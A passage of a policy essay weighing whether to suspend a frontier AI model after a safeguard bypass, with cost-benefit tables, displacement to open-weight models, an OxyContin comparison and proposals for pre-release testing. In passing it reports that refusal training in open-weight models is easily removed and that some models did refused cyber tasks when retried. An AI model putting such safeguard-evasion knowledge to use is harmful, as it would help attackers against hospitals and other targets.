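This simple version assumes that the suspension prevents all the extra harm, and so ignores attackers who move to another model.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is worth five cents a day to each of its 100 million legitimate users, or $5 million a day in total. If withdrawing it would prevent $2 million of harm a day, the model should stay up, because users would lose $3 million more each day than the withdrawal saved.

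Suppose the bypass creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm h is $10 million a day, although on almost every day nothing happens. A ten-day suspension saves (10 − 5) × 10 = $50 million before the cost of disruption, K, so it is worthwhile if K is less than that. The table shows how the answer changes with the probability if K is $20 million.

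| Daily chance of disaster | h per day | (h − b)T for ten days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $950 million | Suspend |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million | Suspend |
| 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | $0 | Keep the model up |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | −$40 million | Keep the model up |

Halving the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 reverses the decision, but nobody can measure such a small difference. At the higher rate, a disaster would happen about once in 27 years. Officials would need about 164 years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the rate was below 1 in 20,000.

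They would have to estimate the probability from its parts instead. Suppose a disaster requires four things to happen on a given day: a capable attacker obtains the bypass, decides to use it, gets a working attack and defeats the target's defences. If an analyst gives each step a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the result is 1 in 10,000 and the official should suspend the model. If an equally competent analyst gives each step 8%, the result is about 1 in 24,000 and the official should leave the model available. In June, Lutnick named the military users he feared, but Reuters' account of his letter includes no estimate of how likely they were to get access or how much damage it would do.

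The length of the suspension also matters, and a shorter one can be harder to justify. With K at $20 million, a ten-day suspension is worthwhile if h is above $7 million a day, but a two-day suspension needs an h above $15 million, because the same disruption brings fewer days of protection. Officials and customers rarely know the length in advance. On 18 June, the forecasting company FutureSearch expected Fable 5 back around 22 July but thought it could plausibly take until the end of January (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). Fable 5 returned in under three weeks, but a company that had to plan for seven months might have rebuilt its product around another model by then.

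Some people would suspend the model even when the expected harm from suspending it is close to the expected harm from leaving it available, because users can catch up on lost work but nobody can undo a disaster. That is a good reason to give a disaster more weight than its dollar cost. But the extra weight also makes the rule easier to abuse, since an official can justify almost any suspension by guessing a tiny probability and multiplying it by a huge loss.

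A narrower remedy makes the decision less sensitive to the guess about the chance of disaster. Suppose that switching off one capability stops the bypass just as well, and costs users $500,000 a day plus $1 million in disruption. A ten-day restriction is worthwhile if h is above $600,000, which corresponds to a daily chance of disaster of about 1 in 167,000. Analysts who disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 could still agree on this restriction.

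### Ways to lower the cost

Giving customers notice would lower K, because they could finish urgent jobs and test a replacement, but the danger continues during the notice period. In the example with h at $10 million and b at $5 million, three days' notice gives up $15 million of the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers K by more than $15 million. Attackers would also learn from a public warning that a serious bypass exists and how long they have left to use it. Notice is therefore easier to justify for slow biological misuse than for a cyberattack.

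A staged shutdown could start with new accounts and automated agents and leave hospitals and other essential services until last. This protects the public only if the early stages remove the attackers' access, but attackers may already have old or stolen accounts. The developer would also need to know which customers provide essential services. That is difficult when a hospital uses the model through another company's software, and Anthropic could not even sort its users by nationality in June.

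Exempting defenders would answer much of the open letter's complaint. If the June order had exempted the organisations that Lutnick approved two weeks later, they could have kept using Mythos 5 throughout. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals less restrictive safeguards. The main objection is that an exempt account becomes more valuable to thieves. Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Exemptions also tend to favour large, well-known organisations. An independent researcher or a small hospital's technician may need the model just as much but be unable to get on the list in time. An American official may also give an ally's agencies lower priority than his own.

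A fallback model is the easiest measure to prepare, and Notion's switch to Opus 4.8 shows that a company can get one working overnight. But the fallback may do worse on difficult tasks or break a customer's product by behaving differently, so the customer has to test it beforehand. It can also slow down if everyone switches to it at once, a possibility the study of pull requests had to account for. If the bypass also works on the fallback, officials may want that model withdrawn too. A fallback from the same developer offers no protection if an order covers all of that developer's models. To guard against this, companies need a second supplier and have to keep paying to test their products on both.

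## Unrestricted alternatives and models that cannot be recalled

A company that wants a backup nobody else can switch off can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, and so can an attacker. If the downloaded model is nearly as good as the one a regulator has withdrawn, the withdrawal deprives honest customers of a product but does little to hinder attackers.

### What an order could still reach

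Nobody can recall published weights, and people who have them can often undo the model's refusal training easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers hardly needed to do so with two Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but did them when the testers tried again.

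A government can still act against the organisations that distribute or use the model.

| Target | What an order could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Close the download page | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud providers | Stop them running the model for customers | Copies on private or foreign servers |
| Businesses | Forbid them to build products on the model | Individuals and criminals |
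| Government agencies | Keep the model off official devices | Everyone else |
| The developer | Stop new versions, if it is within reach | Every version already published |

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced in Congress in October 2026, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The bill would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

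The US government has little influence over a Chinese developer. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, was already on a US blacklist when it released the model in June. The model also runs on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, as James (2026) reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, so cutting off American chips would not necessarily stop it.

Most of these measures would affect people who obey the law. Orders to cloud providers might also hinder some criminals, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own. But this obstacle does not last long. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

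### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models in time, by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with that of the oldest hosted model that performs as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. On the index it used, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

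AISI measured cyber abilities separately in July. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

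| Date of estimate | Abilities measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

AISI had found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, does not show further narrowing, but the two organisations used different tests. AISI also warned against applying its result to other abilities, so a regulator cannot infer the lag in biology from a cyber lag of four months.

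The benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This criticism probably applies less to AISI's results, because AISI built its own tests.

A short lag also does not mean that an open-weight model can replace the best hosted one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded scores on one general index on 17 June, five days after the suspension. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a hosted model released 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 scored 60. The lag looked small because it was measured against a model that GLM-5.2 had already matched, and it does not show how long open-weight developers would need to reach 60. AISI similarly said that its figures do not predict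 whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, claimed in June that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027 (Chen and Soni, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic*). He was promoting his own company, but if he is right, permanently withdrawing Fable 5 would have kept its abilities from attackers for little more than half a year.

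### Where Fable 5's users went

Usage data from June 2026 suggest that some developers turned to open-weight models during the suspension, but don't show how many of them had used Fable 5. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from companies' products to many models. Within four days of becoming available there, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 went offline, daily traffic to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 grew about 50-fold between 16 June and the end of the month.

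But GLM-5.2 only became available on 16 June, so it started from almost nothing. Open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's traffic in June, up from 11% in April, and most of that traffic went to DeepSeek. Anthropic still received 61% of spending, about the same as in April, so most of its customers seem to have stayed, probably by going back to Opus 4.8.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on OpenRouter, a similar service, goes further and claims that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. The article says GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7% over the same period, but the zero is wrong, because the article's own daily figures show an older GLM model carrying between 1% and 2% of traffic before the suspension.

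The same figures give a rough upper limit on how much of GLM-5.2's traffic would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), which is 15% of the roughly 2.1 trillion that GLM-5.2 was handling each week by the end. But if Anthropic would have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, it missed out on about 1 trillion tokens a week, or nearly half of GLM-5.2's traffic.

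Use of GLM-5.2 might have grown quickly even without the June curbs, since the model was good and cheap. Chen and Soni cite a study by the research organisation RAND in which Chinese models' worldwide share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, when no American model had been suspended. Some experts told Chen and Soni that the curbs had increased demand for GLM-5.2, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, also describes the shutdown as an opening for Chinese companies. But banks and other regulated firms were wary of Chinese models, and large companies take months to change systems. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

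Some of the loss was also temporary. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, mainly because of the government's limits on Fable, but has since rebounded.

None of these figures separates attackers from ordinary users, and none includes people who run GLM-5.2 on a private server. There is apparently no public estimate of how many malicious users Fable 5 had or where they went.

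### The displacement calculation

Displacement can be added to the basic rule for deciding whether a suspension is worthwhile. Let s be the share of misusers who move to another model, and a the fraction of the help that they get from it. If harm is proportional to help, the misusers who move still do a fraction sa of the original harm. Instead of preventing all the harm h, the withdrawal prevents only

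h(1 − sa)

If 80% of misusers switch to an unrestricted alternative and get 90% as much help from it, 72% of the harm continues (0.8 × 0.9). A withdrawal that seemed to prevent $10 million of harm a day then prevents $2.8 million.

Legitimate users can also switch to another model. If a share u of them switch and keep a fraction v of the value, their loss falls from b to b(1 − uv). The next table covers a ten-day suspension that causes $20 million in one-off disruption. It uses the same hypothetical model as before, worth $5 million a day to its legitimate users. In the cases with switching, 90% of legitimate users switch and keep 90% of the value.

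| Who switches | Harm prevented per day | Users' loss per day | Ten-day gain before disruption | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 million | $5 million | $50 million | Suspend |
| Misusers only (s = 0.8, a = 0.9) | $2.8 million | $5 million | −$22 million | Keep the model up |
| Misusers and legitimate users | $2.8 million | $0.95 million | $18.5 million | Keep the model up, narrowly |
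| The same, but a = 0.15 | $8.8 million | $0.95 million | $78.5 million | Suspend |

Good alternatives therefore don't always count against a suspension, since they also reduce the losses it causes. In this example, if both groups switch, the suspension is worthwhile whenever a is below about 0.88.

An official has to avoid subtracting the help available from alternatives twice. Under an uplift trigger, investigators measure only the help that attackers cannot get elsewhere. If h already excludes help available elsewhere, multiplying it by 1 − sa understates the danger.

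The result depends heavily on a, which varies with the task and how testers score it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights, with the leading US models running without their outer safeguards. The next table uses these results to estimate a, keeping s at 0.8 and h at $10 million a day.

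| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Implied a | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 0.60 | $5.2 million |
| Whole attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 0.14–0.17 | About $8.8 million |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0 | $10 million |

The number of completed attacks is probably a better guide to harm than the average number of steps completed, because a thief who gets through only half the steps of a break-in steals nothing. With only ten attempts, though, it is a very rough guide. The simulation also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

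For other tasks, open-weight models are already dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Building an attack from a fix is easier than finding a new flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is. Withdrawing a hosted model over a bypass that helped only with such attacks would achieve little, because attackers could use an open-weight model instead.

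In the June dispute, the value of *a* depends on which tasks are counted. It was close to 1 for the examples Amazon chose, because Anthropic found that much weaker models gave the same answers. If the officials were right that the technique exposed Mythos's full abilities, *a* was probably low. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

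Critics of the displacement argument can also question how much misuse would move to unrestricted models. Some misusers, especially novices, will give up if they have to download a huge model and rent servers to run it. Skilled criminals will switch more readily, and they may do most of the damage. A short suspension may deter only attackers who cannot wait for it to end.

Delaying attackers has some value even if they all eventually switch to open-weight models. Defenders can use the months before those models catch up to find and repair flaws, provided they still have access to the best hosted models.

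Withdrawal can also increase total harm, which happens if sa exceeds 1. This could occur if attackers who switched to a private copy did more harm than before because nobody could stop them. On a hosted service, the developer can notice an attack in progress and close the account, but it cannot see how a private copy is used.

### OxyContin and heroin

The best-measured parallel comes from prescription opioids. After the maker of Opana ER changed its formula, people who abused the drug kept using it but took it in a more dangerous way. When the maker of OxyContin, another opioid painkiller, changed its formula, some people who abused it moved to a different drug.

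In 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin that was hard to crush or dissolve. Penn LDI's *Opioid Epidemic*, a summary from a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that the new version replaced the old one immediately, which sharply reduced the supply of pills that people could easily abuse.

The whole country got the new pill at once, so researchers could not compare places with and without it. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how much people had misused OxyContin before the change. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most earlier misuse. Deaths did rise most in those states, starting immediately after the change.

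Alpert and colleagues found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in those states, possibly because people also switched to drugs such as fentanyl. They attributed "a substantial share" of the rise in heroin deaths to the new pill in their working paper, and were more confident in the published version, where they called the heroin epidemic "largely due" to it.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) looked for the month when the trends changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, when the new pill arrived, and heroin deaths began climbing the next month. Heroin deaths climbed faster where people had previously had more access to heroin and opioids. The researchers estimate that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. On that estimate, sa in the displacement formula was about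 1 and the change saved no lives overall.

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) disputes the link to heroin. It argues that earlier studies overlooked generic oxycodone, which has the same active ingredient and came from other manufacturers. Using detailed sales data, it finds that people switched from OxyContin to the generic pills, and that the new formula had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths. The studies disagree about what people switched to, but none of them finds that changing one product clearly reduced deaths overall.

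This disagreement is a reason to look first at the closest substitutes for an AI model. Someone who loses access to a bypassed model may try another company's hosted model before downloading an open-weight one. If so, a regulator that studied only open-weight models would underestimate displacement.

The comparison with OxyContin has limits. People who depend on opioids will try hard to replace them, whereas a criminal who loses access to a model may choose another crime or give up, so s may be lower for AI. Heroin was also more dangerous than the pill it replaced, while open-weight models are usually weaker than the best hosted ones. The reformulation of OxyContin was permanent, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. The evidence shows that displacement can cancel out the benefit of restricting one product, but not that it usually does.

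Abby Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of a single drug may not be enough, and that treating the demand for drugs could work better. For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is to fix the software attackers target, which makes every model less useful to them.

### Incentives to publish or move abroad

If a regulator can withdraw hosted models but not open-weight ones, this may encourage developers to publish their weights, because no order can end the use of a model once its weights are public. The developer of a hosted model has to monitor and repair it, and risks losing the income from it after a bypass.

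This incentive is probably weak for the leading companies. One 19-day suspension a year would cost a developer about 5% of its annual sales. Publishing the weights would probably cost it far more, because anyone could then sell access to the same model. In June, open-weight developers received 29% of the traffic on Vercel's service but less than 4% of the spending.

A harsher rule would change this calculation. If regulators permanently withdrew every bypassed model, and the average model stayed on sale for two months, a developer might well prefer the small income from an open-weight model to two months of large sales. Smaller companies would give up even less income by publishing their weights, and many already do so to attract attention.

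Customers who have no interest in avoiding safeguards also have reasons to switch. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Chen and Soni that developers outside the United States increasingly saw a significant risk in relying only on American hosted models. AISI also considers it a benefit of open-weight models that no provider can change or withdraw them. Every suspension makes that benefit more valuable to these customers.

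Governments may draw the same conclusion. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, argues that when Washington limits a country's access to AI models, that country has a strong reason to build its own leading models or find less restrictive partners. An American developer would find it difficult to move abroad because its staff, investors and data centres are mostly in the United States, but its foreign customers can leave much more easily.

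### Tests, uniform rules and international agreement

A regulator has to judge an open-weight model before its release, because the model cannot be withdrawn afterwards. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, would require pre-release tests for certain powerful models. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before first releasing a model and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

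Before testing an open-weight model, testers should remove its refusal training, since attackers would do the same. They should also leave a wide margin for capability gains, because people will keep finding ways to improve the model's performance after its release.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly a first test can be done. Its developer, Moonshot, offered it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published preliminary results on 23 July. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, but they had no power to stop the release. A law could require developers to host a model for a period before publishing its weights, perhaps several months for the most capable models. Testers and the public would then find many of the dangers while the developer could still withdraw the model.

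A uniform rule would set the same limit on danger for every model, whether hosted or open-weight. A hosted model could meet the limit with good safeguards, while an open-weight model would have to meet it without them. This would remove much of the incentive to publish weights, but it would be much harder on open-weight developers, whose models let customers keep their data private and help safety researchers. A limit set below the danger of models people can already download would burden those developers without denying attackers anything. But a limit set just above that level could rise with each new release.

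American rules would not bind Chinese companies, which make the leading open-weight models. An international agreement could bind them if China joined and enforced it. China has some reason to do so because criminals could use these models against its own hospitals and factories. But its companies also gain users when the United States restricts American models. A full ban on publishing dangerous models is therefore much less likely than an agreement to test them and share the results before publication. Cheating would be easy to detect because anyone can test a published model, but by then the release could not be reversed.

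Defenders cannot wait for such an agreement. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that software companies can improve security themselves by delivering each fix to users as soon as they publish it. This would help against attackers using any model, including one that no government can withdraw.
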